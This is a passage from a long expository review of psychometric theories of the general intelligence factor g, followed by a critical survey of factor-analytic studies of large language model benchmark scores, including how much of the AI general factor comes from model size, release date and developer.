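Here E is the test-taker's level on the executive processes the item needs, S is their level on the specific processes it needs, and b₁ and b₂ are the item's two difficulties. Suppose both difficulties are 0. Someone with E = 1 and S = 1 has a 53% chance of success. Someone with E = −1 and S = 3 has the same total but only a 26% chance, because strong verbal skills can't fully make up for weak attention.

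Conway and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, each with 200 independent mental processes: 50 executive, 50 verbal, 50 spatial and 50 for fluid reasoning. Each verbal or spatial item used about six executive processes and fourteen from its own domain, while each fluid reasoning item used about fourteen executive processes and six from its own domain. Over 200 runs, a hierarchical model with *g* at the top fitted almost perfectly, with an average CFI of 1.00 and RMSEA of 0.01. Fluid reasoning had the highest loading on *g*, as it does in many human studies. Even an excellent fit therefore doesn't show that a general ability exists, because independent processes can produce the same result.

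Conway and colleagues accept that the executive processes together could fairly be called a general ability if they were interchangeable, but they argue that attention consists of several distinct abilities, each of which should contribute separately to *g*. In their simulation, three of these abilities did: inhibition (suppressing an automatic response), updating (replacing old information in memory) and shifting (switching between tasks).

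The result was different in three existing sets of real data, where updating predicted *g* (with coefficients of 0.53, 0.68 and 0.68) but inhibition and shifting did not. Conway and colleagues attribute this to the tasks, each of which probably measures several processes at once. That is plausible, since attention tasks often measure individual differences unreliably. But the theory's main advantage over Thomson's is that it specifies the processes, and this evidence doesn't yet support its account of them.

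### Differences between people and processes within a person

Even if a single cause explains the differences between people's scores, it might not describe how any one person thinks. Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden made this argument in 2003, and Peter Molenaar developed a related one in 2004. Factor analysts usually test many people once each. Their data can support the claim that Anna and Eva score differently because they differ in *g*, but they would need evidence from Eva herself to show that her own *g* produces her answers.

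Typing shows how far the two can diverge. In this invented example, three typists each work once at a relaxed pace and once in a hurry:

| Typist | Relaxed: words per minute | Relaxed: errors | Hurried: words per minute | Hurried: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 30 | 6 | 40 | 9 |
| Intermediate | 50 | 4 | 60 | 6 |
| Expert | 70 | 2 | 80 | 3 |

If we average each typist's two sessions, faster typists make fewer errors, and the correlation between speed and errors is −1. A factor analyst would reasonably infer a general typing skill that improves both speed and accuracy. But every typist makes more errors when typing faster, so someone who used the factor to predict changes within a person would wrongly expect a beginner to make fewer errors by speeding up.

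Molenaar used the ergodic theorem to explain when the two kinds of structure agree. Roughly, everyone must follow the same statistical process, and that process must not change over time. Children learn and old people forget, so abilities often fail the second condition. Mutualism also gives reasons to doubt the first. One person may do well on a battery because of an exceptional memory, another because of a gift for language, and a third because they have no particular weakness.

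This argument means that psychologists can't infer how a mind works from correlations between people. It doesn't refute a causal *g*, though. Something that differs between people, such as the efficiency of their neurons, could cause all their scores to differ even if it hardly changes within anyone from day to day.

### The case for a causal g

In *The g Factor* (1998), Jensen made the most thorough case that *g* is a real property of the brain. According to Dalliard, his main evidence beyond the positive manifold comes from genetics, brain physiology, reaction times and the prediction of practical outcomes. Supporters also cite the near-perfect correlations between the general factors of different test batteries.

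Under Thomson's model, two batteries have the same general factor if all their tests draw at random from one pool of elements. The correlation between two tests that draw on fractions p and q of the pool is then √(pq), whether or not they belong to the same battery. Dalliard thinks the agreement between batteries contradicts the model, because different tests would draw on different elements and so produce different general factors, but this is only true if the batteries draw on different pools. The agreement therefore doesn't show whether *g* is one ability or the total of many.

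Genetic evidence also gives some support to a general ability. Twin studies estimate that genetic differences account for 50–80% of the variance in intelligence scores among the people studied (a heritability of 0.5 to 0.8). Jensen also found that tests with higher *g* loadings tended to be more heritable. A mutualist can explain the first result by supposing that genes influence each K value separately, but van der Maas and colleagues could reproduce the second only by letting the genetic influences on different abilities correlate slightly, at around 0.01 to 0.09. They admit that correlated influences weaken the idea behind their model, though correlations this small are far from a single general cause.

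The Psychologist reports that about half the variance in intelligence scores is stable from age 11 to about 80. This shows that the tests measure something lasting, but it could be a set of many abilities rather than a single general one.

Researchers have found many correlates of *g* in the brain but do not agree on its cause. They have proposed processing speed, working memory, a region of the prefrontal cortex, and the efficiency of mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. Tredoux puts the correlation between brain size and intelligence among adults at about 0.4, or 16% of the variance. A larger brain might have more of a general ability, but it might equally have more of Thomson's elements, or higher limits on many separate abilities.

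A causal *g* is the simplest explanation of these findings, since one property would account for all of them. Rival explanations need more assumptions, and Thomson never said what his elements were. But researchers have looked for this property for a century without finding it, so the simplicity of the explanation counts for less.

### Is g a reified abstraction?

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused intelligence researchers of reification, which here meant treating a mathematical summary as an object in the head. He saw no reason to think that the general factor was real, partly because Thurstone could make it disappear by rotating the axes.

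Rotation is a weaker objection than it first appears. Rotating the axes moves the general factor into the correlations between the new factors, as Thurstone later found, and leaves the positive manifold unchanged. Scientists also often infer hidden causes, as biologists did when they discussed genes long before anyone knew what genes were made of. Tredoux adds that Thomson's supporters do this even more, since they replace one unobserved entity with thousands.

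Biologists, however, justified genes with evidence from outside the original pattern of inheritance, such as what they saw happening to chromosomes. Gould's charge is therefore fair against anyone who infers a general ability from factor analysis alone, but it doesn't show that the ability doesn't exist. Shalizi compares factor analysis to a stopped clock, which may happen to show the right time but gives no evidence about what the time is. He concedes that his criticisms of the method don't themselves show that *g* is unreal.

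Shalizi also says that hardly anyone offers an argument for *g* other than factor analysis. Dalliard replies that Jensen filled a long book with other arguments, which seems to settle that point, though most of the evidence also fits rival theories. Shalizi's example uses 2,766 independent abilities that look like a single factor. In a LessWrong discussion also titled *g, a statistical myth*, a commenter defends him by quoting his statement that he didn't mean this as a serious picture of thought. The commenter adds that Shalizi's case would be more convincing if he had a credible alternative.

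Akbay argues in *Psychometric Intelligence Research* that the deeper problem is circular reasoning, because psychologists use test scores to define intelligence, to check the tests and to support the theories. Early thermometers had a similar problem because they responded to air pressure as well as temperature. Physicists solved it by using better instruments to improve their theories of heat, then using those theories to build better instruments. Akbay thinks intelligence testers improved their instruments without a comparable theory. Mutualism and process overlap theory are attempts to supply one.

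### What evidence could separate the theories?

More correlations between ordinary test scores won't settle the matter. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, revived the sampling model, and *Measuring mental capacity* later showed that it is statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's. Some versions of mutualism are also equivalent to factor models. The theories do make different predictions about other kinds of evidence:

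| | Causal *g* | Sampling | Mutualism | Process overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations between single processes, each measured separately in adults | Positive | Near zero | Positive | Near zero |
| Effect on other processes of permanently improving one | None, unless it is *g* itself | None | They gradually improve | None |
| Tests with the highest *g* loadings | Those that depend most on the general ability | Those that use the most elements | Those whose processes give or receive the most help | Those that use the most executive processes |

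Measuring single processes would be the clearest test, but the trouble with inhibition and shifting tasks shows that nobody can do it reliably yet. Training is more practical. In the sixteen-ability simulation, raising one ability's K by 1 eventually raises that ability by 1.14 and each of the others by 0.19. A training study would need many participants and a long follow-up to detect such small gains. The training would also have to raise K, the ability's limit, because an ability pushed above its limit would fall back. So a training effect that fades or doesn't spread to other abilities wouldn't rule out mutualism.

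Van der Maas and colleagues say that a strong *g* in infancy, or infant scores that predict adult intelligence well, would also be a problem for their theory. So far the evidence mostly supports them. One classic study found essentially no correlation between scores in the first three years of life and scores at eighteen, and correlations between tests are much lower at seven and twelve months than in older children. But tests for infants measure different things from tests for adults, so a defender of *g* can say that the infant tests miss the general ability.

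In a later note, *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), Shalizi suggests that statisticians might also look beyond correlations to the geometry of the scores. If one factor determines everyone's expected scores on ten tests, those expected scores lie on a line in ten-dimensional space. Thousands of independent abilities would let them spread in every direction. Random error also spreads out real scores, so he offers this only as an idea to develop.

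Biology could provide the most direct evidence. A single property of the brain that correlated almost perfectly with *g* would be very hard to explain under mutualism, and van der Maas and colleagues say that finding one would be the best way to refute their theory. They also think the full explanation may combine all three ideas, with some processes mattering far more than others, abilities helping one another develop, and tests overlapping in what they measure.

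## What do factor analyses of AI benchmark scores find?

All the theories of *g* start from the fact that people's test scores correlate positively. Since 2023, researchers have checked whether the benchmark scores of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do too. Most of the studies found that they do, and more strongly than people's test scores. The number of factors found ranges from one to eight.

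### How strongly benchmark scores correlate

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) published what they believed was the first factor analysis of AI benchmark scores, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a collection of tests ranging from school mathematics to summarising news articles. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, although a few pairs had correlations slightly below zero.

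Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied many more models. In March 2024 they downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were slight variations on one another, so Ilić and Gignac removed the near-copies and kept 591. All 66 correlations between their twelve tests were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99. The average was 0.73, compared with 0.45–0.50 in people.

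Ilić and Gignac think reliability explains part of the difference. Half of their tests had hundreds or thousands of questions, and a model doesn't get tired or lose concentration. But reliability can't be the whole explanation, because even the six shortest tests correlated at 0.63 on average.

The tests were also very similar. None was spatial, and nine of the twelve came from one benchmark, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of school and professional subjects. Three of these nine combined knowledge questions from several subjects, and they correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were almost the same test. The verbal parts of Wechsler's test are also similar, but in people they correlate at only 0.55–0.60.

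More varied batteries give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 15 benchmarks using rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, so individual correlations can be far off, but the median is more trustworthy.

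In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used a leaderboard from July 2026 on which 96 model configurations had scores for all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model run at a particular reasoning setting, so one model can appear several times. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or long tasks that require software tools. These four correlated with the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with one another.

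*AGC-Bench* (2026) finds the same pattern even in creativity tests, with a single factor accounting for 81.5% of the variance in 83 models' scores across six creative domains. The figure was still 76.8% after the researchers controlled for fluid reasoning. So that measure of reasoning doesn't fully explain why the creativity scores correlate, but a broader general ability could explain the rest.

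Not every set of AI scores produces a positive manifold. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed the scores of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless questions that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. This is expected, because a model that refuses almost everything will pass the first kind of test and fail the second. A single factor accounted for 47% of the variance and fitted very badly (RMSEA 0.32), and the researchers settled on three factors. One of these, truthfulness, was almost unrelated to how strictly a model refuses.

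The range of models also affects the results, as the range of pupils did in the invented table. Epoch AI points out that one of its benchmarks includes models from 2019 to 2025, which would rank in much the same order on almost any test. Another includes only models released since December 2024, which could easily rank differently on different tests.

### One factor, three or eight

Burnell and colleagues found three factors:

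- Comprehension, which affects tasks such as answering questions about a passage.
- Language modelling, or predicting the next word of ordinary text.
- Reasoning, which affects mathematics problems and pattern puzzles.

The three factors correlated at 0.22 to 0.51 and together accounted for 82% of the variance. The model fitted poorly, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26, both far from the usual standards. Burnell and colleagues attribute the poor fit to the small sample of 29 models. They repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples, and it grouped the tasks in nearly the same way. This agreement is reassuring about the method, but it doesn't make up for the small sample.

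In a sample this small, a few models can strongly affect the factors. Two versions of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, had estimated reasoning scores 3.6 and 3.1 standard deviations above average, while no other model scored above 1.04. Based on the sum of squared scores, these two models account for 78% of the variance in reasoning. A third, much smaller InstructGPT model scored 4 standard deviations below average on language modelling and accounts for more than half of the variance in that factor. The separation between the factors could therefore largely reflect what instruction training did to a few models. Burnell and colleagues note that such training teaches a model to give useful answers, which is a different goal from predicting ordinary text.

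Ilić and Gignac first used CHC theory to sort their tests into four broad abilities (fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge), with a general factor above them. This hierarchical model failed because it gave two of the abilities negative leftover variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model didn't fit well either. They finally used a bifactor model in which every test loads on a general factor and the reading and knowledge tests also share a narrower one.

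The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, with an average loading of 0.81. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) report in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that an earlier version of the study, by Ilić alone, found a single factor accounting for 85%. The final model's fit was good by CFI (0.984) but mediocre by RMSEA (0.089). Ilić and Gignac chose its structure after others had failed on the same data, and they let three pairs of tests correlate for reasons outside the factors. The tests correlate so highly that the large general factor doesn't depend much on these choices, but the narrower factor needs checking on new AI models.

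The analysis found no separate factor for fluid reasoning. One of the three tests that should have defined it was HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. HellaSwag correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two tests, both mathematical, but at 0.95 with a reading test. The missing factor would fit Gustafsson's view that fluid reasoning and *g* are the same, but Ilić and Gignac sensibly don't draw that conclusion, because they consider their reasoning tests "at best, acceptable".

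Ruan and colleagues instead used PCA on the eight benchmark scores of 77 models from 21 families (sets of related models of different sizes). They left out instruction-tuned models. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three for about 97%. They interpreted the first as general capability, the second as reasoning and the third as programming.

They wanted to predict scores. For example, they fitted a formula based on components of this kind only to weaker models, then used it to predict how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks. Components can be useful for prediction whether or not they correspond to separate abilities.

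*IQ Test for LLMs* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most factors, with eight. The researchers tested 60 models on 44 tasks and used principal axis factoring. Language models suggested names for the factors, and the researchers edited the names. The factors include general language understanding, long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning.

Tasks with the same format often loaded on different factors. For example, two tests of whether one sentence follows from another loaded on separate factors. Answering questions about a passage and summarising a news article, however, loaded on the same factor. Benchmarks with similar labels therefore may not measure similar things.

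Some of the eight factors have weak support, though. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, loads at 0.68 on the graduate-level reasoning factor, but no other task loads above 0.42. The factor may therefore mostly reflect that one benchmark.

Two 2026 studies found only one factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, also with principal axis factoring. The factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. Zhu also kept one factor, and the four benchmarks that imitate paid work did not form a factor of their own.

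### Do subjects within one exam form separate factors?

The benchmark Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 expert-level questions in eight subject areas, and leaderboards sometimes report a score for each area. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson tested whether these areas reflect different abilities. They used 29 models' answers to 428 multiple-choice questions, after dropping 85 that every model got wrong.

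They conclude that the exam measures one general reasoning factor. Their main evidence is an omega coefficient of 0.998, which they interpret as the share of the variance that comes from the general factor. Their formula is

ω = (Σλ)² / [(Σλ)² + Σ(1 − λ²)]

where λ is a question's loading. The first sum grows with the square of the number of questions and the second only in proportion to it, so omega approaches 1 in any long test. If all 428 questions had a loading of just 0.3, the factor would account for only 9% of the variance in each question, but omega would still be 0.98. The formula also takes its loadings from an IRT model with a single ability, so it has no way of detecting a second.

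Sharma and colleagues' other evidence is better. Subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variance in the first three components of the answers. Random labels would explain about 1.6%, so the subject makes only a small difference. After the researchers removed the general factor, questions from the same subject were no more closely related than questions from different subjects.

But the models got only 17% of the questions right on average, and some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. So much noise could hide real differences between subjects. Sharma and colleagues also had too few models for a confirmatory factor analysis. Their results are a good reason to distrust the separate subject scores but weaker evidence that the models have only one ability.

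### Why the studies disagree

The studies used different rules to choose the number of factors:

| Study | Models | Tests | Rule | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity | 3, correlated |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then model fit | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of the variance | 8, uncorrelated |
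| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis, with other checks | 1 |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | 8 (safety) | Model fit and parallel analysis | 3, correlated |

Kaiser's rule is especially lenient when there are nearly as many tests as test-takers. With 60 models and 44 tasks, random scores would typically produce more than a dozen eigenvalues above 1, the largest of them a little over 3. Maimon's factors changed little when the researchers removed a random 30% of the models, which is some evidence that they aren't just noise, although some stability is inevitable when 70% of the sample stays the same.

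Maimon and colleagues also required their factors to be uncorrelated, as Thurstone did in 1938. Their eight factors might hide a general ability, as his seven did, so their result doesn't contradict the studies that found one.

Some datasets can be described with either one factor or several. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a first factor that explains almost 70% of the variance, which its authors consider consistent with one general ability. But parallel analysis of the same data allowed up to three factors, and they used three in their main experiments.

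The factors found also depend on which benchmarks are in the battery. Defining a factor usually takes several tests, and a battery of ten or twelve benchmarks may include only one or two that depend on a given narrow ability. With 27 or 44 tasks, narrow factors are more likely to appear. Burnell and colleagues could find a language modelling factor because four of their tasks measured how well a model predicts ordinary text. Most later batteries leave such tasks out.

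Missing scores cause another problem, because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. Zhu started with 421 configurations but could use only the 96 with complete scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) analyses a table with 76.7% of its scores missing. Researchers can drop the incomplete rows, which leaves a smaller and perhaps unusual group of models, or estimate the missing scores from the other benchmarks, which tends to make the benchmarks look more closely related than they are. Ruan and colleagues estimated missing scores, but less than 1% of their scores were missing, so this can hardly have affected their results.

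The percentages of variance are also hard to compare. Zhu's data alone produce three different figures for the first factor or component:

- 79.4% of the total variance, using PCA.
- 74.5% of the variance that the tests share, using factor analysis with three factors.
- 100% of the shared variance, using factor analysis with one factor, because there is no other factor to take any of it.

Comparing average correlations is fairer. The first eigenvalue is at least 1 plus the average correlation times the number of other tests, as with the ten human tests that correlated at 0.4. Burnell and colleagues' 27 tests had an average correlation of 0.56, which gives 1 + 26 × 0.56 = 15.6, so a first principal component would account for at least 58% of the variance. For Ilić and Gignac, it would account for at least 75%.

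Burnell and colleagues' data therefore contain a larger first component than data from most human test batteries. Their largest factor accounts for only 33% of the variance because rotation divided the common variance among three factors. Their paper's argument that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic" is also accurate, since models can differ mostly in overall level and still have different strengths.

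Zhu tested whether these different strengths matter for prediction by leaving out one of the twelve work benchmarks at a time and predicting each model's score on it from the other eleven. The average squared error was 0.037 lower with three factors than with one (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. Three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better. But the advantage was small, and it reversed when Zhu used decision-tree methods instead of linear ones.

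More factors don't always help. Hardy and colleagues found that the most flexible of their six structures fit best by RMSEA but predicted held-out answers much worse than an ordinary bifactor model. One factor seems to describe most of the differences between AI models on the usual benchmarks, and a few more add real but modest detail.

### Intelligence or achievement?

Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" (AGA). They avoided "artificial general intelligence" partly because their battery had no spatial tests and partly because they weren't sure that the models were intelligent. Gignac and Szodorai had argued that intelligence is the capacity to complete new tasks. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of text, so its scores might instead reflect what they called "artificial achievement".

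Later papers use other names. Haznitrama and colleagues use "general capability" factor, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses *G* for the first component of 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. These names all refer to an AI general factor, but it may not be the same factor in each paper. Johnson and colleagues compared the general factors of different test batteries in people, but none of these AI studies made that comparison for AI systems.

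A general factor could reflect either intelligence or achievement, because achievement tests produce one too, as Deary and colleagues found with exam results in England. Among AI models, a general factor could appear simply because some developers used more and better training data, which improved their models' answers in every subject.

Ilić and Gignac consider Detterman's two-level challenge to IBM's Watson. At the first level, engineers could add data and algorithms to suit the IQ tests. At the second, they could add nothing, and only success at this level would count as true intelligence. Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models partly meet the condition for the second level, because developers know they shouldn't train a model on the benchmarks used to test it.

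That assumption is generous, because developers who know the rule may still break it, and a model can also learn from questions very similar to those on the test. Ilić and Gignac add that models often fail to apply what they have learned to new situations, and they leave the question open. They didn't know how much text most of the models had learned from, so they couldn't measure the learning efficiency that matters for Chollet's definition of intelligence.

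### Do tests of basic cognition follow the general factor?

Haznitrama and colleagues approached the problem by using tests that depend less on knowledge. Their benchmark, NeuroCognition, adapts three tests that psychologists use to study basic mental functions:

- Raven's matrices show a three-by-three grid of patterns with one missing, and the test-taker has to work out what belongs in the gap.
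- The spatial working memory test hides tokens in boxes. The test-taker has to find them without reopening boxes that can't contain one.
- The Wisconsin card sorting test asks the test-taker to match cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape. The rule changes without warning.

Each test has a text version and a picture version. In the second and third tests, the models received a full record of their earlier moves, so they had to use the information but didn't have to remember it.

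Across ten recent models, the overall NeuroCognition score correlated at 0.86 with the average score on eleven standard benchmarks. This average should be close to the AI general factor, because ten of the eleven benchmarks had high loadings on it. Models that are better at coding and science questions also tend to be better at these basic tasks. With only ten models, however, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.50 to 0.97.

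The picture version of Raven's matrices was an exception, correlating just 0.09 with the benchmark average. Psychologists regard Raven's matrices as one of the best tests of fluid reasoning, which usually loads highly on *g* in people, so the low correlation could mean that the AI general factor is missing something central to human intelligence. But the confidence interval is very wide, from about −0.57 to 0.68.

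The picture version may also measure how well a model perceives images. People averaged 81% on it and found the text version harder, while the models generally did better with text. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that some models had described visual features that weren't there. But scores on the picture version correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, a later set of Chollet's grid puzzles. This suggests that it does measure something about abstract reasoning, although the correlation comes from only six models.

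Some of the scores were also unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 out of 1 on the easier picture version of the spatial memory test, with a standard deviation of 0.38 over three identical attempts. This is a clear counterexample to Ilić and Gignac's argument that models perform more consistently than people. A test with this much random variation can't correlate strongly with anything, even if the ability it measures is closely related to the general factor.

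Most models also differed from people in which versions of the tests they found difficult, which the overall scores don't show. Haznitrama and colleagues compared how scores varied across the versions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had patterns similar to people's, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.79. The other eight models' correlations were near zero or negative, so they didn't tend to struggle on the same versions as people.

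The 156-model factor analysis didn't include any of the NeuroCognition tests. Researchers would have to run those tests on many more than ten models to tell whether basic cognition forms a factor of its own.

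## Is the general factor in AI scores an ability, or a by-product of size, date and developer?

AI models differ in ways that people don't. One model may have a hundred times as many parameters as another (the adjustable numbers that training sets), may have come out five years later, or may come from a much richer company. Any of these differences could make a model better at everything, which would produce a general factor whether or not models have a general ability. Studies that adjust for size or date find that the factor gets smaller but doesn't disappear.

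### Models are not a sample of individuals

Statistical tests usually assume that the test-takers are independent. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of models, are versions of a few base models. Developers make these versions by training an existing model a little further, blending several models into one, or storing a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. Such entries are less independent than the schoolboys Spearman tested, even though some of the boys may have been brothers.

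Copies make a sample look larger than it is. Suppose that 4,000 models consist of 100 variants of each of 40 base models, and that the scores of two variants of the same base correlate at 0.5. A standard formula from survey research gives the number of independent models that would estimate an average equally well:

4,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 79

Models also learn from much the same text, because developers all collect it from the internet. A model that has absorbed more of this text tends to know more about every subject in it. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute adds that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones and aim at benchmarks they already know. If they raise scores on all the benchmarks together, the scores will correlate.

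Other features of the sample push the correlations down. Kearns notes that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, which would narrow the range of ability and tend to weaken correlations. So the correlations among published models could be higher or lower than those among all the models developers have trained.

### How much of the factor is size?

Kearns analysed 4,395 models from the leaderboard, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The scores came from 19 multiple-choice tasks, such as spotting sarcasm, keeping track of shuffled objects and naming the shape that a piece of code would draw. Scores on every pair of tasks correlated positively, with correlations ranging from 0.11 to 0.93 and averaging 0.64.

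For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its parameter count, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. Size explained 12% to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task. After the subtraction, the average correlation between tasks was 0.48, and a few correlations had become slightly negative. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, out of a possible 19.

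Size therefore accounts for part of the general factor, but there is still a first component that explains about half the variance, about as much as *g* explains in people. Among models with the same number of parameters, those that do well on one task still tend to do well on the others.

The thesis goes further and calls the general factor illusory, a stand-in for size. This conclusion comes from a second analysis, in which Kearns fitted five factors to the same scores in several ways:

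| Scores | Size in the model? | Shares of common variance, largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The dominant factor in the first row is broken up in the last. The transformation must be responsible, rather than the inclusion of size, because the middle row has almost the same split without size.

The transformation replaces each score with log[(score − c) / (1 − score)], where c is the score that guessing would earn. This stretches differences near the guessing level and near the maximum. On a task with five options, where c is 0.2, the gap between 25% and 30% becomes three times as wide as the gap between 60% and 65%. This is reasonable because five points can mean more at one end of the scale than in the middle. The transformed scores also fit the factor model better, but the transformation doesn't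 control for the size of the AI systems.

Adding size to the model, as Kearns did, does not rule out a general factor either. Size predicts the factors in the combined model, but they still contain the differences that size produces. Size explains 38% and 55% of the variance in the two largest factors in the last row (R² of 0.38 and 0.55), which corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.62 and 0.74. If size were the only thing connecting these two factors, they would correlate at about 0.62 × 0.74 = 0.46. A general factor could therefore still exist above them, as one appeared above Thurstone's primary abilities once he let them correlate.

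Kearns also reports that including size improves two statistics that balance fit against complexity. This is good evidence that size helps predict scores, but size would do so whether or not models have a general ability.

Another of Kearns's results counts against the idea that the factors are only a stand-in for size. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated the five factors from the other 18, fitted their relationship to the lowest 80% of scores on that task, and then predicted the top 20%. The factors predicted better than parameter count alone on all 19 tasks, with an average squared error of 1.16 compared with 3.56. If they were only a stand-in for size, they should have predicted no better than size itself. Because the test used all five factors together, it doesn't show how much the general one contributed.

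A factor may also reflect both size and ability. People with larger brains tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests, but researchers don't conclude from this that *g* is an illusion. If adding parameters makes a model more capable, size is one cause of its ability, and controlling for size also removes some of the differences in ability between models. In Shalizi's analysis of cars, size was a good description of what the features had in common. Parameter count describes the general factor in AI scores less well, explaining 47% of the variance in Kearns's dominant factor and 25% in Ilić and Gignac's.

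Hardy and colleagues found that a model's size affects its scores mostly through the general factor. After they allowed for who had submitted each model and how it had been tuned, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the general score by 1.05 units. It raised the part of the scores specific to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, by 0.52, and changed the parts specific to the other five benchmarks by between −0.08 and 0.13. The effect on the general factor hardly changed from one random sample of questions to another. We would expect these results if larger models have more of a general ability, but also if they simply remember more of everything they have read.

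Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of scale. A small model trained on a lot of text can beat a larger one trained on less, and Kearns didn't adjust for the amount of training text or computing power. Differences in these may explain some of the remaining correlation of 0.48.

### How much of it is the release date?

Scores can correlate strongly just because a sample mixes old models with new ones. In this invented example, two models come out in 2022 and two in 2025:

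| Model | Year | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2022 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2022 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2025 | 80 | 90 |
| D | 2025 | 90 | 80 |

Across all four models, coding and law correlate at 0.95. But in each year, the better coder is the worse lawyer.

To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only how far each model scored above or below the line. The main analysis covers 19 well-known models on five benchmarks: MMLU, grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). Depending on the benchmark, scores rose by 9 to 34 points a year, and release date accounted for 47–72% of the variance.

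Removing the trend cut the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations stayed positive, with an average of 0.71. A model that is good at programming for its date also tends to be good at science for its date, so the positive manifold doesn't come only from mixing older and newer models.

The adjustment is crude, though. Krakauer notes that progress sped up around the middle of 2024, so a straight line probably leaves some of the trend in the data. Developers also often release small and large models together, and these differ in size but not in date. Finally, date is only a proxy for better training methods, more data and more computing power, some of which may improve a real general ability.

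### Is the factor breaking up?

Krakauer also argues that the general factor rose and then fell. On this account, it was strongest when every company was building larger versions of the same design, and it weakened as companies began to specialise, for example in models that reason at length before answering. The evidence comes from dividing the models into four periods and analysing four benchmarks in each:

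| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

These groups are far too small to support the claim. With four models, at most three eigenvalues can be above zero, however many abilities the models have. The eigenvalues for four benchmarks must add up to 4, so those three average 1.33. A second eigenvalue above 1 is therefore unsurprising in the last period, even though it passes Kaiser's rule.

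The paper reports this eigenvalue as 1.88, which can't be right because the first component takes 64% of the total of 4, or 2.56, leaving 1.44 for all the others. The error probably comes from dividing by the number of models in one step and by one less in another, which inflates the eigenvalues most in the smallest groups. Correcting it gives 1.41. The same correction reduces the second eigenvalue in the first period from 1.24 to 0.83, which no longer passes Kaiser's rule.

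Krakauer accepts that the last group is too small for a significance test and calls the second factor only suggestive. Parallel analysis found no second factor in any group large enough to test.

The paper gives more weight to the two middle periods, each with all five benchmarks and seven models. Between these periods, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%, which implies that the average correlation fell from about 0.90 to 0.71. Krakauer calls this real divergence between designs. But with seven models, the 95% confidence interval for a single correlation of 0.90 is about 0.45 to 0.99, and for 0.71 it is about −0.09 to 0.95. Averaging the ten correlations reduces this uncertainty less than averaging independent ones would, because they all come from the same seven models.

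Even a real fall could have come from two other differences between the periods. The average score rose from 59% to 80%, which left the best models less room to differ, and the later period was only half as long. Both differences would make the models more alike and so weaken the correlations, just as keeping only the three best French pupils did.

### Why removing a general factor creates negative correlations

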